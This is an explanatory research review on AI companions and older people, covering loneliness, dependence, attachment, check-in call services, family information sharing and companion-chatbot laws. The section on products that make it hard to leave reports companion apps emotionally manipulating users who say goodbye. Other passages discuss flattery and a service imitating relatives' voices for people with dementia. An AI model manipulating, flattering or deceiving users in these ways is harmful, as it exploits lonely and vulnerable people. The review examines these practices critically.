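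De Freitas and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which ordinary people, trained to listen with empathy, rang participants two to five times a week for about ten minutes. Within four weeks, the participants were less lonely. CareCall and similar services use AI to ring people who live alone. A town choosing between human and AI callers would need to know how much of that benefit remains when an AI makes the calls.

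## How far is the fear of dependence borne out?

Some people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, but the available figures suggest they are a small minority of users. People who talk to chatbots for longer, or mainly to manage their feelings, tend to be lonelier and more dependent, but no study has shown that chatbots cause this. The best evidence that AI reduces human contact comes from an experiment with people who used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, so a chatbot may replace human contact even when the user isn't emotionally attached to it.

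### What counts as dependence

Frequent use of a chatbot, fondness for it, emotional dependence on it and displacement of human contact can each happen without the others, and researchers measure them differently. A man who asks a chatbot for crossword help six times a day uses it frequently but may not mind losing it. A widow who chats to one for ten minutes on Sundays may be fond of it and still sleep well when it is offline. She is emotionally dependent on it if she can't calm down without it, and it has displaced human contact if she has stopped ringing her sister because she talks to it instead.

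| | What it means | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Talking to the agent often or for long | Minutes a day or days a week |
| Attachment | Feeling close to it and wanting it near | Ratings of closeness, or of expected grief at losing it |
| Emotional dependence | Needing it to manage feelings, or struggling to limit its use | Agreement with statements about distress and loss of control |
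| Displacement | Talking to it in place of people | Changes in time spent with people or number of contacts |

Some studies measure "problematic use" instead of emotional dependence. The concept comes from research on gaming and smartphones and covers preoccupation, difficulty stopping, hiding one's use from others and interference with sleep or daily tasks. The two overlap, but problematic use could also describe someone who loses sleep asking a chatbot about history without depending on it emotionally.

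### Older users in Guangzhou

Of these studies, only the Guangzhou survey was devoted to older people. Chen and colleagues counted people as companionship users if, in the previous three months, they had used AI for company, to share everyday experiences, to express emotions or to seek reassurance. Of the 427 people aged 60 and over, 168 qualified. Most were not heavy users, and 43 talked to AI for company on five or more days a week.

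At the average LSNS-6 score of 15.7, users were 1.2 points less lonely than comparable non-users (1.175 before rounding). This gap shrank by 0.587 points for every five extra points on LSNS-6. The first three rows of the table give Chen and colleagues' predictions for people at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of human contact. The last row shows where their fitted lines would meet if extended.

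| LSNS-6 score | Non-users' loneliness | Users' loneliness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.668 | 5.059 | 1.610 |
| 16 | 6.009 | 4.868 | 1.140 |
| 20 | 5.349 | 4.678 | 0.671 |
| 25.7 | about 4.4 | about 4.4 | 0 |

The predicted gap is 1.175 − 0.587 × (LSNS-6 score − 15.7) ÷ 5. It reaches zero at a score of about 25.7, ten points above the average. A person with that score would name roughly five to eight relatives or friends in answer to every question. Few respondents can have had that many, so the estimate of where the gap closes assumes that the linear trend continues where there is little data. People with so many friends also tend to have low loneliness scores already, which leaves less room for a difference to appear.

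Chen and colleagues then analysed only the 168 users, measuring dependence with four statements, such as "When I feel upset, I rely on talking with AI to calm myself". The other three covered feeling unsettled when the app was unavailable, finding it hard to limit conversations and struggling to manage emotions without them. The average score was 2.69 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point of dependence was associated with 0.752 more points of loneliness, after adjustment for human contacts, frequency of use and other circumstances. Frequency of use had no clear link with loneliness.

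Users were less lonely than non-users, but among users, the more dependent were lonelier. By a rough calculation that combines the two results, a user would have to be about 1.6 points more dependent than average (1.175 ÷ 0.752), or about 4.25 out of 5, to be as lonely as a similar non-user. Few users are likely to score that high, so most could be less lonely than non-users even though the most dependent were not.

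The survey can't show whether dependence or loneliness came first. A man may lean on Doubao because he is lonely after his wife's death. A woman who chats to it every evening instead of going out dancing with her neighbours may become lonely as a result. Depression may also make someone both lonely and reliant on reassurance. Chen and colleagues could adjust for only some of these factors, such as a bereavement in the past year.

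The same uncertainty applies to users' smaller social networks. A third of users scored below 12 on the LSNS-6, compared with 17% of non-users. Isolated people may have turned to AI for company, or AI users may have let friendships lapse. The researchers also recruited participants through community health centres and their activities, so they probably missed many people who rarely leave home.

### A month of ChatGPT

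A trial can separate causes better, but only for the factors that researchers assign at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults, with an average age of 40, talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss anything they liked, a daily personal question (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how history had shaped modern technology).

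Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so its results can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from one minute to almost 28. Those who used it for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* summed up the trial as showing that the people with the worst outcomes were those who used ChatGPT most. That describes the results accurately, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so people whose lives got worse during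 the month may have talked to it more as a result.

The results for voice and text are less certain than the random assignment suggests. Among people who spent the same time chatting, those who talked to the chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But the voices also led people to chat for longer, 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, and comparing them with an ordinary voice user could make text look worse even if it did no harm. The advantage of the voices also faded among people who used them for longer.

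People who discussed personal topics with the chatbot were slightly lonelier than those who chose their topics freely, but also less dependent on it. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. This counts against the assumption that a chatbot is safe as long as people talk to it about impersonal topics such as history.

Comparisons of ordinary ChatGPT use can mislead because people choose how they use it. In a parallel analysis of real conversations, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support. Most cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and typing, typed conversations were more emotional. The two analyses counted cues differently,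 but a likely reason for the reversal is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Similarly, people who are becoming lonelier may choose to use ChatGPT more.

### How many people are dependent?

Phang and colleagues found that a small group of heavy users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Most users in the study were fairly neutral or kept to tasks. The average across all users can therefore look harmless even when a few people are in difficulty.

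OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of how many people may be emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. The company looked for signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and found possible signs of heightened attachment in about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

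The true number could be much higher or lower. OpenAI acknowledges that such conversations are hard to detect and that a method sensitive enough to catch most of them will also flag some harmless ones. But people can also be dependent without writing anything that shows it. Someone who gets distressed when ChatGPT is down, for example, can't tell it so until it is working again, and may not mention it then. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a low figure. The estimate doesn't cover companion apps, where dependence is probably more common because people go there for a relationship.

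Figures from questionnaires are higher but still low. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults in August 2024 and again a year later. The average score for problematic use in the second survey was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven people (6%) scored above the midpoint, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree". In the Elon survey, 24% of social users said they would miss AI a lot, which suggests that many more people are attached to AI than dependent on it.

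Suh and her co-authors found that people who were more motivated to use AI in 2024, whether for information, entertainment, company or escape from their problems, reported more problematic use in 2025. What they used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, while frequency accounted for 18%.

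The 60% figure is probably too high. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the scale for problematic use was designed partly to detect people who turn to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Someone who uses AI to manage feelings will score higher almost by definition.

Loneliness at the start of the study had almost no correlation with problematic use about 14 months later (0.03), but people who were lonely at the end reported more problematic use (0.29). The loneliness may have developed alongside the problematic use or after it. A sample of 114 people may also have been too small to detect a modest effect of earlier loneliness.

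The participants had all taken part in an earlier five-week experiment, in which some used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk about subjects such as personal struggles and stress, while others carried on as usual. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two groups in problematic use, dependence or loneliness. This is reassuring about trying a chatbot for comfort, but less so for people at high risk, because those who dropped out before the follow-up were more likely to have had a mental health condition (74%, compared with 47% of those who stayed).

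Older participants in Suh and colleagues' study reported more problematic use than younger ones, and those in Fang and colleagues' month-long trial tended to be slightly more dependent by the end. Only four of Suh and colleagues' participants were over 65, so neither result is strong evidence about people of 80. Both do suggest that dependence is not limited to teenagers.

### A loop from loneliness to less contact

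The more serious fear is that a chatbot could keep people lonely by making loneliness easier to bear. For example, a lonely man talks to a chatbot, feels better, and so doesn't ring his friend. After a few months the friend stops ringing him, and he becomes lonelier and talks to the chatbot more. There is some evidence for each step, but no study has followed the same people through all of them.

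It is fairly clear that people with less company turn to chatbots for it. The year-long study found that people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. Those with fewer close contacts were more likely to say companionship was their main reason for using it, and they told it more about themselves. Only 12% of all respondents gave companionship as their main reason, but 51% described their relationship with the chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

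The relief is also real, though it was brief in the experiments. It is much harder to establish whether using chatbots leads people to see less of each other. *Living with AI Companions* followed up 439 Character.AI users after about a year. The more intensively people were using chatbots by then, the less time they spent with others in person (a standardised association of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. People who already saw few others may have had more time for chatbots. Almost two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the follow-up, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform.

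A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence of displacement, but not of the loop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they went back to using AI.

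These people used ChatGPT as a tool rather than a friend, and productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them. When they had to do without it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. A man who can't ask ChatGPT about a dripping tap may ring his brother-in-law, and they may end up talking about football. If AI takes over practical help, people may therefore lose an occasion for other kinds of support.

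This complicates the case for practical support, which older people accept most readily. Reminders probably replace little human contact, since few people have a friend who rings to remind them to take their tablets. Asking an agent instead of a neighbour may replace more. The experiment is only one study, though, and its result for loneliness at two weeks was not far below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.03). Participants knew they were giving up AI and may have made a point of going out. They also evidently had people to ask, and isolated people may not.

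The Character.AI and Guangzhou surveys seem to conflict on whether AI companionship goes with feeling better or worse. In Zhang and colleagues' American survey, people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, especially if they used it intensively and disclosed a lot. In Guangzhou, companionship users were less lonely than non-users. Much of the conflict may come from the choice of comparison group. The American survey included only Character.AI users, so it compared people who wanted company with people who wanted entertainment, and wanting company from an app is itself a sign of lacking it. The Guangzhou survey compared companionship users with people who did not use AI for company, some of whom lacked company just as much.

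The studies still disagree about people with few human contacts. In Guangzhou, the gap in favour of AI users was widest in this group, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign that chatbot companionship weakened the link between having a small network and low wellbeing. Their participants were much younger, and 68% of the conversations that some of them donated included romantic or intimate role-play. It would be unwise to predict Doubao's effects on older people in Guangzhou from Character.AI's effects on much younger users, or the other way round.

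### Is it attachment?

Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and the people who care for them. It holds that distress makes people seek out someone they see as protective. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas argues that people's relationships with AI companions show the theory's four usual signs:

- they keep the companion close (some Replika users leave it open while they work);
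- they are distressed when they lose it;
- they turn to it for comfort;
- it gives them the confidence to do other things, such as talk to people.

He considers the evidence for the last sign the weakest. The evidence on closeness is striking but varies by product. In one study he describes, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about. Replika users chose an app that offers a relationship, so the contrast doesn't show that Replika would have the same effect on other people.

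Other psychologists are not convinced. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that the bonds can matter to people, but conclude that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. This is partly a dispute about words, since a woman who cries when her companion app changes is upset whatever the bond is called. But the distinction affects what to expect next, because losing an attachment could resemble bereavement, whereas she should get over the loss of something closer to a habit more easily.

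De Freitas suggests that companions also appeal to people's wish to look after someone. An agent can act as if it were lonely, hurt or in need, so leaving it seems like abandoning somebody as well as giving up a source of comfort. He thinks older people may be especially vulnerable to this if they have lost the relatives or pets they used to care for. He predicts that people who feel responsible for an AI will withdraw from others more than people who merely enjoy its company, but nobody has yet tested this.

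### Products that make it hard to leave

Companies exploit this wish most clearly when a user says goodbye. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all five used emotional manipulation at that point. One companion replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described grabbing the user's wrist to stop them leaving. Such replies made people in a general sample stay longer.

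People can stay longer in a conversation without becoming dependent. Some may reply out of politeness or amusement and then delete the app. But companion apps usually make more money when people use them more, and a company that measures only time spent could easily assume that people who keep replying out of guilt are enjoying themselves.

Flattery is also often suspected of causing dependence. A chatbot that always agrees with you may be more pleasant to talk to than a sister who says a quarrel was partly your fault. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists less flattery and less unhealthy emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. Both changed at the same time, along with much else, so this doesn't show that flattery caused the reliance. Testing that would require giving people chatbots that differ only in how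 readily they agree.

Warmth on its own does not seem to explain dependence. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used the expressive voice talked for longest but did not end up more dependent than those who typed. OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to respond differently when a user seems too reliant on it, for example by encouraging contact with other people. The company estimates that this cut undesirable replies in such conversations by about 80%, but the estimate does not measure whether users then contacted other people.

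### When the companion changes

Users who depend on a companion are vulnerable to changes made by the company that runs it. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when a company updates their companion's personality. The best-documented case is Replika's removal of erotic role-play. De Freitas describes research in which Replika users' Reddit posts became sadder afterwards, and more of them contained signs of poor mental health. Many users wrote as if the companion they knew was gone.

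OpenAI's move to GPT-5 drew a similar but weaker reaction from ChatGPT users. Months later, in February 2026, some were trying to recreate the older model for themselves (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Such feelings are probably less common than Reddit posts suggest. In Phang and colleagues' survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, the heaviest users expected only slightly more distress than others if ChatGPT's voice or personality changed.

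De Freitas also reports a study in which Replika users predicted how much they would mourn various losses. They expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a pet. They did not expect to be more disappointed by its loss than by the other losses, so the feeling seems to be closer to grief than to a customer's annoyance. However, people in De Freitas's loneliness experiments did not always predict their own feelings accurately, so these predictions may be wrong too.

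Older people may be less able than younger people to replace an AI companion they lose. A 30-year-old who loses GPT-4o can look for instructions online, but in Guangzhou, 26% of companionship users needed another person's help to operate the app they already had. A familiar robot that starts speaking in a new voice could also confuse someone with memory problems.

### When reliance may be reasonable

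Many people rely on things they would find it hard to lose, such as a hearing aid, a dog or a nightly radio programme. Suh and colleagues cite critics who argue that heavy use of ChatGPT is a disorder only if a person has lost control of it and it causes distress and disrupts their life. Some questions meant to detect dependence would also pick out healthy relationships. Chen and colleagues, for example, asked whether people relied on talking to AI to calm down and felt unsettled when it was unavailable, and many happily married women would say yes to both about their husbands.

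The argument is strongest for someone with no alternative. If a housebound man of 85 whose friends have died talks to a chatbot every evening and it helps him sleep, it seems harsh to treat his reliance as a symptom. The wider gap among isolated people in Guangzhou fits this view, though it doesn't prove it.

One good reply is that a husband may notice that his wife has stopped eating, and an update can't replace him overnight. Another is that somebody else often decides that a person has "no alternative". A council that has given the man a chatbot may feel less pressure to find him a visitor. Zhao and colleagues' participants found people to ask once they had to. A few isolated people might do the same, to their families' surprise, but others would only lose the one conversation they had.

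A dependence score doesn't show whether someone has given anything up for a chatbot. A housebound man who has lost nothing by relying on one might score 4 out of 5, and so might a woman of 70 who has given up her choir to stay in with Replika. A researcher could tell the two cases apart only by asking what each person used to do.

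## On what conditions do users, families, clinicians and lawmakers accept it?

Older people are most willing to accept a conversational agent if it adds to human company without replacing it, is clearly identified as a machine, keeps what they tell it private, leaves decisions to them and can contact a person when they need one. These conditions are hard to meet together, because an agent can alert somebody to trouble only by sharing information about its user, and a safeguard that sends people elsewhere for help takes a decision away from them. The laws on AI companions in New York and California deal mainly with disclosing that the agent is a machine and with suicide.

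### Who else is listening

For *Not in the Café*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held focus groups in early 2025 with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. Residents tried two voice agents, one that suggested events from the facility's calendar and one that planned meals. They then discussed drawings of an older woman whose AI companion had got to know her. In one scene, she starts eating a slice of cake and the companion reminds her that her doctor said she is pre-diabetic. The researchers showed this scene in three versions, with the woman alone, with her son, and with friends in the café.

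Residents' answers depended heavily on who else could hear. One thought the reminder was a wonderful idea as long as the user had programmed it. Another objected to hearing it in front of friends, calling such information "my business, not all my friends' business". In a second set of drawings, the companion remarks in front of visiting relatives that the woman hasn't been to an event for over a week. A resident described this as "sort of tattling on you" and said that people had not moved there to report to their families.

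Praise was more welcome. One resident would have liked to hear the companion say how glad it was to see them at yoga. Such a remark also reveals where someone has been, so the objection seems to be partly about embarrassment, not only about information. Several residents would also accept medication reminders in front of other people.

Residents were happy to receive suggestions they could turn down. When one chose something the meal planner had not recommended, it accepted the choice and suggested a smaller portion, and an onlooker approved because it "wasn't judgmental". Most residents did not want the AI to book events or order groceries by itself. One argued that older people need "to be challenged to make decisions". Many of Wolfe and colleagues' interviewees similarly feared that letting a machine think for them would weaken their minds.

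A companion could check whether its user is alone before mentioning her health, but it would have to monitor the room to do so. LaRubbio and colleagues suggest a simple control that the user sets herself. The residents' own remedy was to unplug the device, which stops it listening but also switches off the reminders and emergency help that older people most want from it.

Residents did not see a companion as a substitute for one another. One said that if someone stopped coming to an activity, the call to come down should come from "a person that's your age" and not from a daughter or a machine. These residents lived near people their own age. Someone living alone in a flat may have nobody to make that call, and the study can't show what she would accept instead.

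### When families want to know

A daughter who lives three hours away has good reason to want to know if her mother is skipping meals, but her mother may have equally good reason to keep that private. Earlier field studies found that systems showing relatives an older person's daily activity gave the relatives peace of mind, though it is the older person who has to live with the device. In research by Clara Berridge (who also led the Oregon survey), cited by LaRubbio and colleagues, residents of independent living facilities wanted more control over whether they consented to monitoring.

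Advance consent could settle some of these disputes. Residents in the focus groups would accept firmer nudges if they had agreed to them beforehand or if there was a medical need. The mother could, for example, let the agent tell her daughter about missed tablets but not about missed lunches with friends. She would need to be able to change these permissions later without her daughter's help.

Dementia makes this question much harder. The South Korean service A.I.ways Call imitates relatives' voices on the telephone to comfort people with dementia and relieve stress on their carers, according to Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea*. Relatives who get repeated calls through the night may be very grateful for it. But most of the Oregon panel disliked the idea of a carer letting them mistake a machine for a human, and imitating a relative goes much further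 than that.

It is also less clear that agents relieve families much. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* describes a South Korean pilot that combined a smart speaker with automated check-in calls. The older people became less depressed and anxious, though there was no comparison group. Their family carers' average score on a burden scale fell from 17.1 to 16.2, which could be chance. Carers did feel less strongly that their relative depended on them alone, but only one question on the scale measured this. The carers were not heavily burdened at the start, so the pilot is a weak test of how much an agent could help carers who are.

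### When a safeguard interrupts

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when a user seems too reliant on it. Some older users hear such advice as a rejection, even though it seems to be what the public wants. In *Designing with Tensions*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) asked the 18 people who had described why they confide in AI about what happens when it refuses to continue, changes its tone or refers them elsewhere.

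Several people felt pushed away by suggestions to talk to friends. They had often turned to AI because it was midnight or because they did not want to burden their families, so they had already ruled out talking to friends. One woman who lived alone thought she would have "a breakdown" if AI refused to help when it was her only option. Others objected to losing control. A 50-year-old man said AI was controlling him when it referred him to a friend.

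Sudden reminders that the agent is a machine caused similar problems. One woman described a chatbot that began with strong encouragement and ended by saying what it was not, which left her feeling "totally being wiped off". Everyone in the study knew they were talking to software, so she seems to have minded the change in manner more than the fact that it was a machine.

Some got around the safeguard by rephrasing the question or trying again later. One man said he would ask one AI after another until he got the answer he wanted. A strict rule in one product can therefore lead a distressed person to switch to a product with a looser one, and the first company would see only that the conversation ended.

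The participants wanted some limits. The woman who feared a breakdown accepted that the system might refuse to give medical advice, and another participant thought criminal matters might call for firm rules. For emotional conversations, they preferred to choose whether to continue or stop, or to see a quiet warning sign on the screen. One suggested that the system detect earlier signs of distress, such as someone repeatedly mentioning that they can't sleep, instead of waiting until it had to step in.

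Shi and colleagues accept that a system must still interrupt when there is a credible risk of serious harm. They acknowledge that letting people decide when to stop could deepen their reliance on AI or delay professional help. Their interviews can't show how large these risks are. Some of the strongest statements described how participants imagined they would feel, and all the participants were already willing to confide in a chatbot. A fair test would give users the same advice at random either before or after they have finished talking, and count how many then contact someone.

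### Calls with a person behind them

South Korea's check-in calls avoid some of this trouble because people monitor them. CareCall began in a district of Busan in November 2021, after a law required more attention to people at risk of dying alone. It was calling about 6,000 people by October 2022 and about 30,000 by March 2025.

Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023) studied a pilot in Seoul from the perspectives of users, developers and the part-time workers who monitored the calls, in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*. Some of the researchers were Naver employees. The users were mostly low-income men in their 50s and 60s who answered regularly, so the study probably missed people who disliked the calls and stopped answering.

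The agent rang users once or twice a week and chatted for two or three minutes. Software then summarised what they had said about meals, sleep, health, exercise and going out, and flagged emergencies such as chest pain. A worker checked the recordings and rang anyone who seemed unwell. In this pilot, the AI calls supplemented the calls most users already had from welfare or health officers.

Users liked being asked how they had slept. Some found the agent easier than a person. One was too depressed to accept friends' dinner invitations and felt uncomfortable refusing them, and another felt sorry for a health officer who had to ring at weekends. But the people who cried on the telephone did so when a human worker called. One of them told the worker that without the call she would not have spoken that day.

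The agent saved a lot of time. One worker, who looked after 26 people, thought her own calls might last half an hour. Calling each person twice a week would then take 26 hours, but she worked only 16 hours a week. Two three-minute AI calls to each person produce at most 2.6 hours of recordings. If she made two ten-minute calls to each person herself, they would take under nine hours, not counting unanswered calls and follow-up. Calls of that length reduced loneliness in the trial of trained human callers. A town willing to keep calls short could therefore provide more human conversation than her half-hour estimate would allow.

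Users could not always get human help through the agent. Many feared collapsing alone and wanted it to call an ambulance, but the developers refused to promise this because they did not trust it to detect every emergency. Users also asked for lunch deliveries, a repaired refrigerator or someone to go with them to the doctor. The part-time workers in Seoul could only sympathise and pass these requests on. Workers are much more useful if they can arrange help themselves, as in some other municipalities, where welfare officers monitored the calls and could enrol people in the free lunch programme.

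Users give up some privacy in exchange for this support. Naver later gave CareCall a memory for health, meals, sleep, pets and places visited. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared calls to 66 people who had this version with calls to 81 who did not, and interviewed nine users. People told the version with memory more about their health, and often found it more personal and supportive. Some were uneasy about what it remembered on sensitive health topics, and others tired of its questions about illnesses that were not going to change. The memory also gives the officials who monitor CareCall more to read about its users.

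CareCall may also help people with dementia, though the evidence is weak. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*, followed 80 people who received two calls a week for 31 weeks. Their median score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 8.5 to 6.0. The study had no comparison group, and one of the research team's affiliations was Naver Cloud. For people who lived alone but had a carer, such as an adult child, the researchers explained the study to the carer and obtained the carer's consent. This is a usual way to protect people who may not understand a study, but it lets the carer decide whether the person receives the calls.

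In August 2026 the South Korean city of Chungju announced a smartphone service that looks for unusual patterns in activity (소, 2026, *충주시, 9월부터 AI로 24시간 어르신 돌봄 서비스*). If someone leaves their phone untouched for a long time, the service sends an AI message to check on them, followed if necessary by a phone call and then an emergency team. This is closer to what the frightened users in Seoul wanted, but it monitors people all day, whereas CareCall listens for a few minutes a week.

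Naver has given CareCall its own terms of service and is extending it from local governments to private care, Newsway reported in November 2026. As it expands, the people listening to users may work for a private company rather than a city office. They may respond more quickly, but they can't necessarily enrol anyone in a public lunch programme.

### An agent that carries family news

Mitsuno, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent–Grandchild Relationships*, used a chatbot to try to interest relatives in each other. For ten days, 52 pairs of Japanese grandparents and grandchildren who lived apart each chatted with it separately, about five times a day. It asked about sleep, meals, plans and where they were. In half the pairs, it sometimes told one relative what the other had said, for example that a grandson had also eaten pasta.

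| Outcome | Chatbot shared news | Chatbot did not share news |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparents who described a closer connection | 14 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| Grandchildren who described a closer connection | 16 of 26 | 6 of 26 |
| Score on a standard closeness scale | no reliable change | no reliable change |

The written answers favour the chatbot that shared news. One grandparent said it "made me want to see them". But participants knew whether their chatbot might share their news, and the question encouraged them to credit it with a change. The closeness scale showed no such benefit, although that comparison was weak because the researchers excluded the scores of 23 of the 52 grandparents, who had failed an attention check. Average anxiety fell over the ten days among both grandparents and grandchildren. Sharing news made no clear difference to this, although among the grandchildren the difference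 between the two groups' changes narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatting caused the fall.

The researchers did not count calls or visits, which would have been the best evidence that the agent brought people back into contact with each other. Still, the design has an advantage over the companion that told relatives about missed events, because both sides agreed to it and both shared information. The grandmother who revealed what she had for lunch also learned what her grandson had, rather than only being reported on.

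### Doctors and companion robots

Many doctors like the idea of companion robots. In 2023, Elizabeth Broadbent, Murali Doraiswamy and colleagues published a poll of 307 physicians on Sermo, an online network for doctors. Of these, 69% agreed that social robots could provide companionship, relieve isolation and potentially improve patients' mental health. About as many thought insurers should pay for the robots if they proved effective.

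Broadbent and Doraiswamy have since written a paper about ElliQ with Dor Skuler, the head of the company that makes it. That doesn't make the poll wrong, but it gives them an interest in how the results are interpreted. The doctors were also predicting what would help other people, and it is easy to agree that a robot "could" relieve isolation. They supported insurance cover only if the robots were proven to work.

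Clinicians may be more cautious about AI therapy than about AI companionship. After the Therabot trial, for example, Michael Heinz warned against leaving generative AI unsupervised in mental health care.

### What the law requires

New York's companion law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, gives adults the clearest protection. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* sets no age limit in its definition of a user, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator to tell people that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not give that opening notice more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the notice must appear at least every three hours. A woman who talks to her companion for seven hours would get three notices, while one who has ten short chats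 in a day might get one.

A repeated reminder meets the demand for honesty better than a single notice that scrolls off the screen, as it did for Thongbue Wongbandue, but it can't help someone who forgets it within minutes. A reminder in the middle of a painful conversation may also feel like the sudden change of manner that upset participants in Shi and colleagues' study, although most conversations will end well before the three-hour reminder.

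New York also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline (New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025)). The user has to make the call herself, whereas in Seoul a worker would call her.

California's SB 243 became law on October 13, 2025 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), and most of its requirements took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, but exempts customer service and similar uses (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). The law could well cover a general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users.

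California requires a chatbot's operator to disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human (Counsel Stack's *California § 22602* (2026)). This test suits older people with dementia badly, because a chatbot may mislead them even if it would not mislead other people. The law requires reminders every three hours, but only for users the operator knows to be minors. Companies must also report each year, from July 2027, on how they respond to suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue, according to the California Legislature. A bill to amend the law's main section was before an Assembly committee in July 2026 (LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026)).

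In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The law keeps a person in charge of anything sold as therapy, but does much less for the larger number of people who discuss their problems with general-purpose chatbots that aren't sold as therapy.

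China has paid more attention to older users. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services. Companies would have to encourage older people to name an emergency contact, and would have to alert that person if the user's life, health or property were in danger. Staff would take over a conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. The final rules may differ.

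| Law | Condition it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Honesty for all ages; referral in a suicidal crisis | People who forget the notice; any human follow-up |
| California | Honesty where a reasonable person would be misled; crisis protocols | Regular reminders for adults; people with dementia |
| Illinois | Human responsibility for therapy | Emotional support not sold as therapy |
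| China (2025 draft) | Human help in an emergency; some protection for older users | How much say the user has over what the contact learns |

The Chinese draft would also forbid services that simulate an older user's relatives, as A.I.ways Call does. The ban would protect a father from wrongly believing that his son had called, but the son would then have to answer all eight calls himself.
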